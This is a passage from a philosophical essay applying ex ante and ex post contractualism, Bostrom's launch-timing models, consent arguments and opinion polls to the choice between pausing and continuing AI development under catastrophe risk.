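Each individual's prospects are the same in all four cases, so the ex ante complaints are always 5.0 and 4.66, but each ex post complaint can change by a factor of three or more. Proceeding wins only in the top-right case, where the deaths are correlated and the cures aren't. This case is unfavorable to the young adult, and it is roughly what one would expect of AI, since a catastrophe would kill everyone at once, while AI might contribute to cures for many unrelated diseases.

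This has the strange consequence that a company can make a product easier to justify without making anyone safer. Suppose a company sells everyone an implant that has a 10 percent chance of killing its user. If the implants fail separately, the strongest complaint against selling them is close to 50. If the company links them so that one fault would make them all fail, the complaint falls to 5, although each user's risk of death is still 10 percent.

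The philosopher Victor Tadros, whose argument Steuwer discusses, sees some reason to treat such cases differently. He compares a policy that is certain to kill exactly one person with one that has a 75 percent chance of killing someone, including a 25 percent chance of killing two. Both kill one person on average, but Tadros prefers the second because he thinks there is special reason to avoid making it certain that someone will be harmed. By the same reasoning, a one in ten chance of killing everyone would be easier to justify than certainly killing a tenth of the population. That is hard to accept, even for a contractualist who ignores the value of humanity's future. A catastrophe that kills everyone also destroys what would normally outlast its victims, so their complaints should, if anything, be stronger.

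Curran offers a better defence. She says that statistical averages matter only when they tell us what to expect, and therefore how we can justify a choice to those who lose out. Arthur can't justify letting ten people die by citing a catastrophe that he is almost sure won't happen. But this defence weakens as the risk grows. A government that allows a 10 percent chance of killing everyone can tell the young adult that he will probably be fine, but not that he almost certainly will be.

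### Whether the ex post result helps the patient

No patient has more than three times as much at stake as the young adult, although a complaint of 16.2 against one of 5.0 appears to be a strong argument for proceeding. Each patient has a 27 percent chance of gaining eighteen years and a 10 percent chance of losing two. The 16.2 is the complaint of whoever would have been cured, and it is high because many people might turn out to be that person.

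Rüger would not find this suspicious. He thinks it matters whether anyone actually suffers the harm that a large number represents. The more people who work in an unsafe mine, the more likely it is that one of them will die, whereas giving aspirin to more miners with headaches never prevents anything worse than a headache. Similarly, with more patients, it is more likely that one of them would have lived another eighteen years. A government that considers only each patient's average prospects could overlook that person.

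The argument that people should decide as they would with full information doesn't apply here, though it might seem to protect such a person. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger called Teresa can give them both one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired vision, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The second leaves one of them, at random, with excellent vision, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, so each can expect 0.825.

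The second medicine is better for both children ex ante. But if Teresa knew which child would be unlucky, she would choose the first medicine for that child's sake, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve therefore think she should choose the first medicine now.

They add that the argument has no force if everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, or if full information wouldn't always favour the same option. The second condition holds in the AI example, because someone who knew that a catastrophe was coming would pause, while someone who knew that there would be a cure and no catastrophe would proceed. So the argument can't determine which policy to choose or justify raising the complaint against the pause from 4.66 to 16.2. Ex post contractualists instead have to compare a patient's loss in one possible future with a young adult's loss in another, though no future contains both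 losses.

Steuwer would ask for whose sake the young adult is accepting a 10 percent risk of death. The patient is in a somewhat better position than the unknown Californian in *Wheel*, because we will eventually be able to identify her if development goes ahead without a catastrophe. But when the government makes its decision, no particular patient has a complaint with a weight of 16.2. If the cures really are a matter of chance, the ex post result seems to count more against ex post discounting than in favor of the patient.

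### When the chance of harm counts for nothing

Other ex post views treat the two complaints differently. On Reibetanz Moreau's view, a victim's complaint has full weight only if somebody is certain to suffer the harm. A catastrophe isn't certain, so the young adult's complaint stays at 5.0. The patient's complaint doesn't rise to 18, however many patients there are, because there is a 10 percent chance that proceeding would have killed all of them before any cure arrived, in which case the pause deprived nobody of a cure. Her complaint therefore stays at its ex ante value of 4.66, which is weaker than the young adult's, so this view favors the pause.

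The danger of AI strengthens the young adult's case in two ways, by giving him a complaint and by weakening the patient's. It also makes the view very sensitive to what counts as certain. If a 90 percent chance is close enough, the patient's complaint rises to 18 and the view clearly favors proceeding. Steuwer objects to the same kind of reversal when a coin has a tiny chance of landing on its edge, but here people could reasonably disagree about the 90 percent figure.

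Endörfer's looser test, a one in *n* chance of harm for each of *n* people, has a different problem with correlated risks, because it works only if people face their risks separately. Everyone in the example has a one in ten chance of dying in the same catastrophe. Since there are billions of them, the catastrophe seems more than foreseeable by this test, even though there is a 90 percent chance that nobody dies.

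Zameska uses a version of ex post contractualism that doesn't discount harms for being unlikely. Comparing a loss of fifty years directly with a loss of eighteen favors the pause, even if the risk is one in a billion. Zameska tentatively suggests a discount for the chance that nobody occupies a position, but the young adult certainly exists, so the discount wouldn't reduce his complaint.

Curran gives an example of why such views would be unworkable. A new flight path would save many travellers a lot of time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. She argues that contractualists must discount the inhabitant's complaint before they decide whether the travellers' inconvenience is serious enough to compete with it. If they discount it only afterwards, they can never allow any risk of death for a lesser benefit. A rule that stops patients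 from getting cures because of a one in a billion risk would be much worse than one that delays some flights.

Suikkanen's hybrid view counts the risk as a further burden. If the harm has full weight, as in his treatment of the vaccines, the comparison depends on *w*, the weight of living under a risk relative to its expected loss. At a 10 percent risk, the young adult's complaint is 50 + 5.0*w* and the patient's is 18 + 4.66*w*, so the view favors the pause whatever *w* is. At a 5 percent risk, the complaints are 50 + 2.5*w* and 18 + 5.03*w*, so it favors proceeding only if *w* is above about 13.

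### Chance, or a fact that nobody knows

On Steuwer's own view, we must ask what sort of uncertainty the 10 percent represents. In his example, a fair coin has a real 50 percent chance of landing heads before someone tosses it. After it has landed under her hand, she should still be 50 percent confident of heads, but only because she hasn't looked. Similarly, a lottery won by whoever has the earliest birthday in the year may look random to players who don't know one another's birthdays, but most of them never had a chance.

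AI risk probably involves both chance and ignorance of facts that are already settled. Whether terrorists will misuse a system, or rival governments will agree to inspect each other's laboratories, is more like the result of an election, which Steuwer treats as a matter of chance. Whether a given training method reliably produces safe systems is more like a hidden allergy. The kind of uncertainty can also change over time. Before a company trains a system, how it turns out may be a matter of chance. After training, the outcome is settled, but the company may deploy the system without knowing whether it is safe.

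Zameska thinks this makes the distinction unreliable. The revolver in his example involves chance before someone spins the cylinder and ignorance afterwards, so it matters which moment we choose. Even if a truly random quantum device controlled the trigger, he would say that what matters is the person in front of the gun. Rüger doubts that objective chances exist at the physical level, and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it depends on them. Steuwer answers that sciences such as genetics and meteorology use probabilities to explain events. Ice melts in water because of a probabilistic law, for example, and people's ignorance can't explain the melting.

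The distinction makes little difference to the young adult's complaint. If it is already settled whether AI is dangerous, he has either a full complaint or none, and nobody knows which. Steuwer doesn't discuss this kind of case, but he thinks contractualists should judge actions by the available evidence. That suggests multiplying a full complaint of fifty years by the 10 percent chance that it exists, which again gives 5.0 years.

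The distinction matters much more for the patient. Suppose that, without a catastrophe, AI would certainly produce a drug that works only for the 30 percent of patients who have a certain gene. Nobody knows who has it. A patient with the gene can expect 0.9 × 20 = 18 years if development goes ahead and 2 years if it pauses, so she has a complaint of 16.0 against the pause. A patient without the gene gains nothing from the drug and would slightly prefer a pause, which spares her an expected loss of 0.2 years. The ex ante complaint of 4.66 is the weighted average of these two: 0.3 × 16.0 − 0.7 × 0.2.

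Steuwer would reject the average, and he uses an example to explain why. A doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease *x* and the other has disease *y*, but she doesn't know who has which. She does know that one treatment is better for whoever has *x* and the other for whoever has *y*, so she would be deceiving herself if she thought there was no conflict, even though their interests seem identical when she considers each patient's prospects separately. By the same reasoning, a contractualist shouldn't average the patients who have the gene with those who don't. The strongest complaint against the pause is then 16.0, and contractualism favors proceeding.

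Unlike the complaint behind the ex post figure of 16.2, this one belongs to someone who already exists and would have it whichever policy the government chose. It is the best case for the patient in the example, but it assumes that it is already settled which drug AI would lead to. If AI could lead to any of several drugs, each suited to different patients, and chance determines which one researchers find, then nobody is yet the person the drug would save. The patient is then luckless, and her complaint falls back to 4.66. Beneficiaries are most nearly settled for drugs that researchers have already found, and a pause in developing more capable AI would hardly delay those drugs.

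The table gives each view's figures at a 10 percent risk and the risk at which the two complaints are equal. Someone who holds a given view would pause AI development above that risk and proceed below it.

| View | Against proceeding | Against the pause | Break-even risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ex ante | 5.0 | 4.66 | 9.4% |
| Ex post discounting, one breakthrough | 5.0 | 4.86 | 9.7% |
| Ex post discounting, many separate cures | 5.0 | 16.2 | 26.5% |
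| Guaranteed harm, strictly applied | 5.0 | 4.66 | 9.4% |
| Objective ex ante, cures a matter of chance | 5.0 | 4.66 | 9.4% |
| Objective ex ante, cures settled by a gene | 5.0 | 16.0 | 25.7% |
| Ex post without discounting | 50 | 18 | Pause at any risk |

Whether the danger is already settled also affects what people could learn by waiting. If a training method is either safe or lethal, researchers might find out which during a pause. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that if Teresa could easily find out which child a medicine would harm, she should, and that if she didn't, she couldn't excuse herself by saying the medicine had seemed to be in that child's interest. The same might be true of a company that deployed a system without running an easy test. But a ten-year pause isn't an easy way to find out, because the patient will die before it ends.

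### A pause that leaves some of the risk

The example has so far assumed that a pause removes all of the danger. Suppose instead that a chance *q* of an equally early catastrophe remains, perhaps because a company secretly ignores the pause. The young adult's ex ante complaint against proceeding falls to 50(*p* − *q*), while the patient's complaint against the pause becomes 5.4 − 7.4*p* + 2*q*. Her complaint is slightly stronger because the pause no longer guarantees her last two years.

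If *p* is 10 percent, the complaints are equal when *q* is about 0.65 percent. A pause that removed nine-tenths of the risk would leave *q* at 1 percent, giving the young adult a complaint of 4.5 and the patient one of 4.68. An ex ante contractualist would have to reject this pause, even though it would be very effective by ordinary standards. If the initial risk is higher, a less effective pause can be acceptable. At a 20 percent risk, a pause could leave up to about 11.7 percent and still be acceptable, because the patient is then less likely to survive long enough for a cure.

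A pause might also only postpone the danger. If there is a chance *q* of a catastrophe just after the ten-year pause, the young adult would lose forty years in it instead of fifty, so his complaint against proceeding is 5.0 − 40*q*. The patient's complaint remains 4.66, since she would die during the pause anyway. If the postponed risk is still 10 percent, his complaint is only 1.0, which reflhis 10 percent chance of losing the ten years that the pause would have given him. A pause that only postpones the same risk is therefore very hard to justify to the patient.

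But a 30 percent chance of a cure is also generous to the patient. In the earlier illustration of ten independent drugs, a patient had a 4.6 percent chance of losing her life because of a pause. With that chance of a cure here, her complaint would be much weaker, and the break-even risk for a fully effective pause would fall from 9.4 percent to about 1.6 percent. The expert medians for catastrophe by 2050 were 5 percent with rapid progress and 1 percent with slow progress. If we used these as *p* and *q*, and the catastrophe killed everyone at the outset, the young adult's complaint would be 2.0. The patient's would be 5.05 with a 30 percent chance of a cure and 0.71 with a 4.6 percent chance, so an ex ante contractualist would proceed in the first case and pause in the second.

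## Whether expected benefit can stand in for consent

The patient and the young adult in the last example disagreed because proceeding improved the patient's prospects and worsened the young adult's. If proceeding improved everyone's prospects, nobody would have an ex ante complaint against it. A government could then tell each person that it had acted in her interest. A surgeon might say the same after a risky operation, but surgeons normally need the patient's consent as well.

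Bostrom compares everyone alive to a patient with advanced heart disease. She can expect to live for several more months, with a slowly rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. Bypass surgery might kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years of better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on how she feels about risk, how much she values distant years and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. He argues that superintelligence raises the same questions because people will go on dying of disease and old age without it, which the comparison with Russian roulette leaves out.

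### From 40 years to 1,400

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth minus its median age. A launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. Otherwise, people can expect to live for another 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

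(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The result doesn't depend on the exact figure of 1,400, since a life of 400 years would still give a limit of 90 percent. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 percent.

By the same reasoning, a single round of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, a 17 percent risk of death, would be an excellent bet if the survivors got 1,400 years. In this model, surgery differs from roulette mainly in the prize and the danger of doing nothing, rather than in the size of the risk.

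A pause still allows superintelligence to be built later, though, so someone who lives through it can still get the long life. How much she loses from the pause depends mainly on her chance of dying before it ends.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model makes this trade-off explicit. Before the launch, people die at a constant yearly rate *m*₀ of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch, the rate *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent. Meanwhile safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than people die. His formula for the best launch date implies that they should launch once the risk has fallen to

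(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if it is already lower. The table applies the formula to four speeds of safety research and four starting risks.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
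| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very fast and very slow safety research both favour an early launch. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, while slow research adds very little safety for the people who die waiting. The best wait is longest when research moves at a speed in between. Alarmingly, if research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best policy under this model is to launch with a 19 percent chance of killing everyone (second column).

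That figure depends heavily on the yearly death rate of 2.5 percent, which Bostrom gets by spreading deaths evenly over time for people with 40 years left. Most people with 40 years left are unlikely to die in the next few, and the average person's actual chance of dying in a year is about 0.75 percent, less than a third of that rate. With 0.75 percent, the formula implies that people should wait until the risk falls to 6 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

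Bostrom adds two complications that make the model more cautious. The first is a discount rate, for people who care less about years that are further away. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years counts as only about 33, and an expected 40 years counts as 18. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then drops from 97 to 44 percent. In the timing model, with his original death rate, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. But if life after AI would be much better than life now, discounting can make the model less cautious, because impatient people want that better life to start sooner.

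The other complication is that an extra decade may matter less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. He uses a standard formula in which the value of a life of *T* years is proportional to *T* to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This alone lowers the 97 percent limit only to about 93 percent. The formula reflects only mild caution, since someone with 40 years left would still toss the coin if heads gave her 102 years.

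### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom's more detailed models separate the time before developers can build AGI (AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks) from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which of their methods will still work. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. He assumes they then make very rapid progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years and very little after that.

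A pause therefore adds the most safety just after developers have built the system. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts months or a few years. Speeding up the earlier research is sometimes worthwhile to reach this period sooner. His slogan for the policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model's high death rate matters less here. When he lowered the death rate during the pause to 1/1,400, the best pauses became longer, but not dramatically so at a 3 percent discount rate, partly because most of the safety gains come early.

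In one version, the system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, which average 50 percent. Researchers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A single pass would lower the estimated risk from 50 to about 20 percent, not counting the work done between tests. Letting the launch date depend on such results makes more sense than fixing it in advance. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

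Bostrom's models cover only people who already exist, and he says that they don't support any particular policy by themselves. Nobody can simply choose a launch date, and a badly run pause could drive research into military programmes or less careful countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Häggström suspects that the restriction to existing people serves as a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion as merely the result of one perspective. That is a fair worry about how politicians might use the paper, but a weaker objection for contractualists, who leave out people who will never be born anyway.

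### Who gains from going now

Bostrom says that "our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence is developed reasonably soon". Frick argues similarly that the gamble that is best for one child, Ann, is also best for a million children, because every child faces the same chances. The ex ante Pareto principle would then be enough to justify developing superintelligence reasonably soon, but it applies only if everyone gains in expectation.

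When the alternative is never to launch, almost everyone gains years of life on average from launching. Even a ten-year-old with 65 years left would gain at any risk below about 95 percent. When the alternative is a delay, a different rule applies, which follows from assumptions like Bostrom's but is not his own.

Let *p* be the chance that an immediate launch kills someone, *d* her chance of dying during the delay, and *V* the number of years she can expect after a successful launch. Suppose that the delay removes the danger of AI completely. If the launch happens now, she can expect (1 − *p*)*V* years. If it happens later, she can expect the years she lives during the delay plus (1 − *d*)*V*. When *V* is very long, the years of the delay hardly matter, so she gains from going now only if

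*p* < *d*.

The risk from AI has to be lower than her chance of dying while she waits. The chance that AI produces the long life makes little difference, as long as that chance is the same now and later and the expected gain is still very large.

At recent US death rates, about 2 percent of 30-year-olds and 60 percent of 80-year-olds die within ten years. So if the alternative is a ten-year delay, a 30-year-old gains from an immediate launch only if the risk is below about 2 percent, and an 80-year-old only if it is below about 60 percent. For a one-year delay, the limits are about 0.2 and 5 percent. If *V* is 1,400 and the ten years of waiting also count, the 30-year-old's limit for a ten-year delay falls to about 1.3 percent, and the 80-year-old's barely changes.

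A delay is harder to justify if it leaves some risk *q*. Going ahead now is then better whenever *p* < *d* + *q* − *dq*, where *p* is the risk of going ahead now and *d* is the chance of dying during the delay. For a 30-year-old, a ten-year delay therefore has to cut the risk by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. For an 80-year-old, it would have to remove most of a very high risk.

When the risk is between 2 and 60 percent, the two want different things, so ex ante Pareto does not rank the options. Everyone could gain from going now only if the risk were lower than a healthy ten-year-old's chance of dying during the delay, which is under half a percent.

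Even so, an ex ante contractualist would launch now at any risk up to about 30 percent. At a 10 percent risk, the 30-year-old would lose about 120 expected years if the launch happened now, and the 80-year-old would lose about 690 if it happened in ten years, so the 80-year-old's complaint is much stronger. If we compare a patient who is sure to die during the delay with a healthy child, the break-even risk rises to about 50 percent. In the earlier example, where a cure brought only eighteen extra years, it was 9.4 percent.

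The 80-year-old's advantage is fairly robust. If treatments took ten years to reach her after the launch, she would have only a 40 percent chance of living to receive them, but her complaint would still be worth more than 400 years. Discounting future years at 3 percent shrinks the two complaints to about 3 and 13 years, with hers still the larger. The order would change for someone who thinks years after seventy add little to a life, or who doubts that AI will ever extend lives by centuries.

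So under Bostrom's assumptions, the strongest-complaint rule favours proceeding even when proceeding is a bad bet for most younger people. Because proceeding wasn't in the 30-year-old's interest, the government could defend it to him only by pointing to somebody else who had more at stake, and he never agreed to take the risk for her.

### When people refuse a good bet

People care about more than life expectancy, and Häggström objects that Bostrom considers their wellbeing but largely ignores their other preferences. He imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He doubts that most would say 95 percent, 20 percent or even 1 percent, and thinks they would find the question absurd.

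If a person with 40 years left cared only about the length of her life, it would be surprising for her to refuse a 1 percent risk of death in return for 1,400 years of life. She would have to value the 1,400 years at no more than about 1 percent above the 40. More likely, she doubts the offer, wants the human race to continue or doesn't want anyone to gamble with her children's lives. These are good reasons to refuse, and a calculation of her life expectancy includes none of them.

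Bostrom thinks people's concerns for others roughly cancel out, since a grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man may want an earlier one for his grandparents' sake. Contractualists can set such concerns aside more simply, because the grandchildren and grandparents have complaints of their own. But this still leaves out a person's wish for humanity to have a future. She can't present that wish as a personal burden, as she can her own death, though it may matter more to her than an extra century of life.

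One possible reply is that people don't understand their own interests and would accept the bet if they thought about it properly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes a version that accepts a 95 percent chance of killing everyone in order to extend people's lives.

People are also bad at guessing what others would accept. In the study of hospital patients over eighty that Bostrom cites, the people making decisions for the patients consistently underestimated how unwilling they were to trade a longer life for better health. A philosopher who estimates how much risk eight billion strangers should accept is also choosing for others, and could set the level too high or too low.

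Contractualists could try to build people's attitudes to risk into the theory. Scharding's *Contractualism and risk preferences* proposes permitting only risks below a population's average risk preference. This would rule out a launch that nearly everyone found too dangerous. But suppose half the population would accept a 10 percent risk of dying and the other half only 0.1 percent. The average is about 5 percent, roughly fifty times what the cautious half would accept. Each cautious person could object that the threshold ignores their own attitude to risk, which is the objection Scharding makes to other contractualists. Cibinel's *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) stays closer to individuals by including their attitudes to risk in their complaints.

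Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, describes an argument that anyone choosing for someone else should defer to her attitude to risk if they know it and otherwise assume that she wants to avoid risk. This helps when one option is clearly safer for her. But at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, a ten-year delay is the cautious choice for the 30-year-old, while for the 80-year-old it carries a 60 percent chance of death. A government that wants to be cautious must still decide whose safety to put first.

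### A deal that kills 97 percent

One reader of Bostrom's paper turned the 97 percent figure into a different offer, in which AI could extend the lives of 3 percent of people by 1,400 years if someone killed the other 97 percent now. If chance decides who survives, each person has the same prospects as in the simple model, where there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. In a footnote, Bostrom allows for this by saying that the probability of doom can more generally stand for the expected share of people who die. The reader thought almost everyone would find the offer monstrous. He added that Bostrom's original gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because in the new version some people survive to have children.

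Bostrom answered that he meant his model to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy under certain assumptions, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. The model leaves out how benefits are distributed and how much less an extra year might matter in a very long life. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which some people object to even when everyone had an equal chance.

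The reader replied that the more careful models have the same problem. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best launch date in the timing model comes when the risk is still 32 percent. The matching offer would kill about a third of the people alive at that time. Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology progress could still apply to this version. But that distinction is a moral argument that has to come from outside the model, as does any argument that the gamble is acceptable.

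The lottery is a serious problem for anyone who relies on ex ante Pareto alone. Under that principle, the lottery is justified if it raises everyone's life expectancy, no matter who is killed. Ex post contractualists can object because someone is certain to be killed, and that person's complaint has full weight. If the participants had volunteered and understood the odds, the lottery would still be disturbing, but the losers would have much less to complain about than people entered without their consent.

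### A veto for everyone

In medicine, expected benefit doesn't replace consent when the patient can decide for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that the consent requirement lets one patient with no medical training veto some treatments, even if many expert doctors disagree. The heart patient in Bostrom's analogy can refuse an operation that would very probably help her.

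Doctors rely on a patient's interests when they can't ask her, for example if she arrives unconscious. Frick's argument about Ann fits this pattern, because she is a child and somebody has to choose for her. Young children can't consent to the launch of a superintelligence either. But according to the waiting rule, a healthy child has the least to gain from hurrying. Most people with the strongest reasons to hurry are adults who can say what they want, although someone with advanced dementia may have good reason to hurry and be unable to say so.

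*Risk Ethics* distinguishes a requirement of actual consent, which would give every member of society a veto over actions that expose her to risk, from a requirement of hypothetical consent, which people would give under suitable conditions. Expected benefit is at best evidence of hypothetical consent.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that actual consent can work for projects that affect large groups. Häggström presents Hansson's view as a dilemma. If every affected person has a veto, hardly any large project can go ahead, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. If a majority is enough, the procedure is no longer informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Hansson also objects that asking for consent focuses on whether the public accepts a finished proposal, when people should also be able to help draw up the alternatives.

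Häggström accepts that informed consent as practiced in medicine doesn't fit a whole society, but he still wants AI companies to get the population's collective consent democratically before going ahead. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and he says neither condition holds. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström suggests that consent from a solid majority of the world's population would be a reasonable minimum, and he accuses Bostrom of an elitist mindset for not mentioning consent.

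Both halves of the dilemma apply to a pause as well. A patient who might be cured in time if AI development continues has not agreed to wait. If she can veto a pause and the young adult can veto proceeding, neither option is permitted. This doesn't happen in medicine, because a patient can refuse surgery without stopping anyone else from having it. With AI, one person's choice to accept or refuse the risk would be imposed on everyone else.

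Majority consent avoids the deadlock but gives patients little protection. The world's median age is a little over 30. If people voted only on their own life expectancy, and a ten-year delay would remove the danger, a majority would probably vote to delay at any launch risk above a few percent. The patients and most of the very old would lose the vote, despite having far more at stake, and would lose again each time the pause came up for renewal. Bostrom has a similar worry that if the people who decide are always neither very old nor very sick, each new group may have its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never happen.

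Häggström could say that going ahead needs consent more than waiting does, because people can end a pause if they change their minds but can't undo an extinction. This is a good reason to ask for consent before launching, but it is less convincing to a patient with two years to live, since she can't undo her death either. A pause approved by majority vote would be more legitimate than one decided by a few officials, but the vote wouldn't turn her refusal into consent.

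### What opinion polls can show

Nobody has held a vote on the pace of AI, but pollsters have asked Americans about it. In February 2026, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In an AP-NORC poll published in October, the corresponding figures for the first three answers were 64, 27 and 8 percent, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast".

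These large majorities count against the claim that the American public has agreed to proceed at the current speed, but they aren't majorities for a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Some want this for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. A truck driver in Minnesota told the AP that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to automation. He may well want slower progress without having agreed to patients dying as a result.

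A poll question about pace doesn't specify a chance of dying, in a catastrophe or while waiting for a cure, so the answers can't show how much risk people would take for a longer life, which is what Bostrom and Häggström disagree about. Americans also make up only about 4 percent of the world's population. Few respondents to a national poll have a fatal disease, so the views of people who might die during a pause barely affect the result.

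The answers by age don't clearly follow people's interests either. On Bostrom's account, older people should be keener on speed. The AP-NORC poll partly fits this, since people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 or over. But in a YouGov (2026) poll from late May and early June, 28 percent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 percent of older adults, and majorities in every age group thought it was too fast. Bostrom points out that what people say they want can differ from what would serve them best, because they disagree about the danger, care about their families or misjudge their own interests.

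Even a well-informed world referendum would answer only part of the contractualist's question. A result of 64 percent to 8 would show how many people were on each side, but not how much any of them could lose.

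## Whether the number of people matters

Contractualists object to deciding by numbers when this would spare many people a small loss by leaving one person with a great one. In Scanlon's best-known example, Transmitter Room, a technician named Jones is receiving painful electric shocks, and freeing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* tests several principles against this case. Jones would get no help under a principle of helping the most people, or under one of preventing serious harms only when this causes no misfortune to others. He can reasonably reject both, because he would suffer far more under them than any viewer would from missing part of the match.

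Suppose proceeding with AI development would save everyone on Earth an hour of paperwork a week and raise their incomes by 2 percent. The total gain across 8.2 billion people would be enormous, but no one who missed out would lose anything comparable to a life, so these benefits can't outweigh the death of a catastrophe victim. By the same reasoning, the small comforts of a pause, such as not having to learn new software every few months, can't outweigh the death of a patient.

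Some economic complaints are closer in seriousness to a death than a missed football match is. A family that can't afford medicine might lose a child whom a modest rise in income would have saved, and a truck driver who loses his job to automation suffers more than an inconvenience. It is therefore less clear that the number of people with such complaints should never count in their favour.

### Three views about numbers

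Ignoring numbers is hardest to accept when the harms on both sides are equally serious. If a rescuer can save either one person or five others from death, most people think she should save the five. The philosopher John Taurek thought she should instead give each person an equal chance of rescue, which she could do by tossing a coin.

People who refuse to add up claims don't have to agree with Taurek, as Steuwer (2021) points out in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*. Scanlon lets numbers break ties. Suppose one person is in danger on one side and two on the other. A rescuer who saved the one, or tossed a coin, would act as if the second member of the pair weren't there, and that person could complain. Another method, called leximin, compares the strongest complaint on each side, then the next strongest if those are equal, and so on until one side has a complaint that the other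 can't match.

In the invented example of the patient and the young adult, the two complaints are equal only when the risk of catastrophe is about 9.4 percent. At that risk, Taurek would toss a coin between proceeding and pausing. Leximin favors the pause, because healthy people would be left over after each patient was paired with one. At any other risk, the larger individual complaint decides the choice, even if it is larger by only a few days of life. A rule under which the number of people matters only at a single level of risk is of little use to a government that can't estimate the risk to within several percentage points.

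Limited aggregation gives numbers a larger role. Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, introduces it with two judgments many people share: we should save a large enough number of people from paralysis rather than save one person from death, but we should save the one person from death rather than save any number from a migraine. Voorhoeve's version captures both judgments by counting only "relevant" claims, which are those strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the relevant claims on each side and satisfy the claims on the side with the larger total.

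Voorhoeve bases a claim's relevance on what people would have to sacrifice for one another. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* illustrates this with Xavier and Yolanda. If Yolanda could save Xavier's life by putting up with a headache, she would have to do it. She therefore can't insist on a cure for her headache at the cost of his life, and neither can a million others with headaches. But she wouldn't have to give up her legs for him, so her claim to keep them is relevant, and enough claims like hers could outweigh his.

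This makes a large difference to the example. At a 10 percent risk, the young adult's complaint against proceeding is 5.0 expected years and the patient's complaint against the pause is 4.66, so each is clearly relevant to the other. If there are 100 healthy young adults for every patient, the young adults' complaints total 500 years, against the patient's 4.66. At a 5 percent risk, the patient has the stronger individual complaint, but the young adults' total is still much larger.

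Steuwer supposes, purely for illustration, that a claim becomes irrelevant when a competing one is at least six times as strong. On that assumption, the young adults' complaints stop counting when the risk falls to about 1.8 percent, where 6 × 50*p* = 5.4 − 7.4*p*. The break-even risk therefore falls from 9.4 percent under the strongest-complaint rule to 1.8 percent under limited aggregation. Just below 1.8 percent, billions of people's complaints suddenly count for nothing, which is hard to defend except as a result of drawing a line somewhere.

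Limited aggregation may also be unstable when people join either side. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart describes Horton's argument that some versions let a losing group overtake a winning group even when the winning group gains more and stronger claims. The case for a pause could then fail because more people turned out to need it. Other versions avoid this, but they can reverse the result when two winning groups combine and two losing groups do the same. Hart denies that either problem is fatal.

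### Adding up the deaths

Both policies could kill people, so it is natural to ask which would kill more. The following totals are only illustrative, and they show what someone would conclude by simply adding up the expected deaths.

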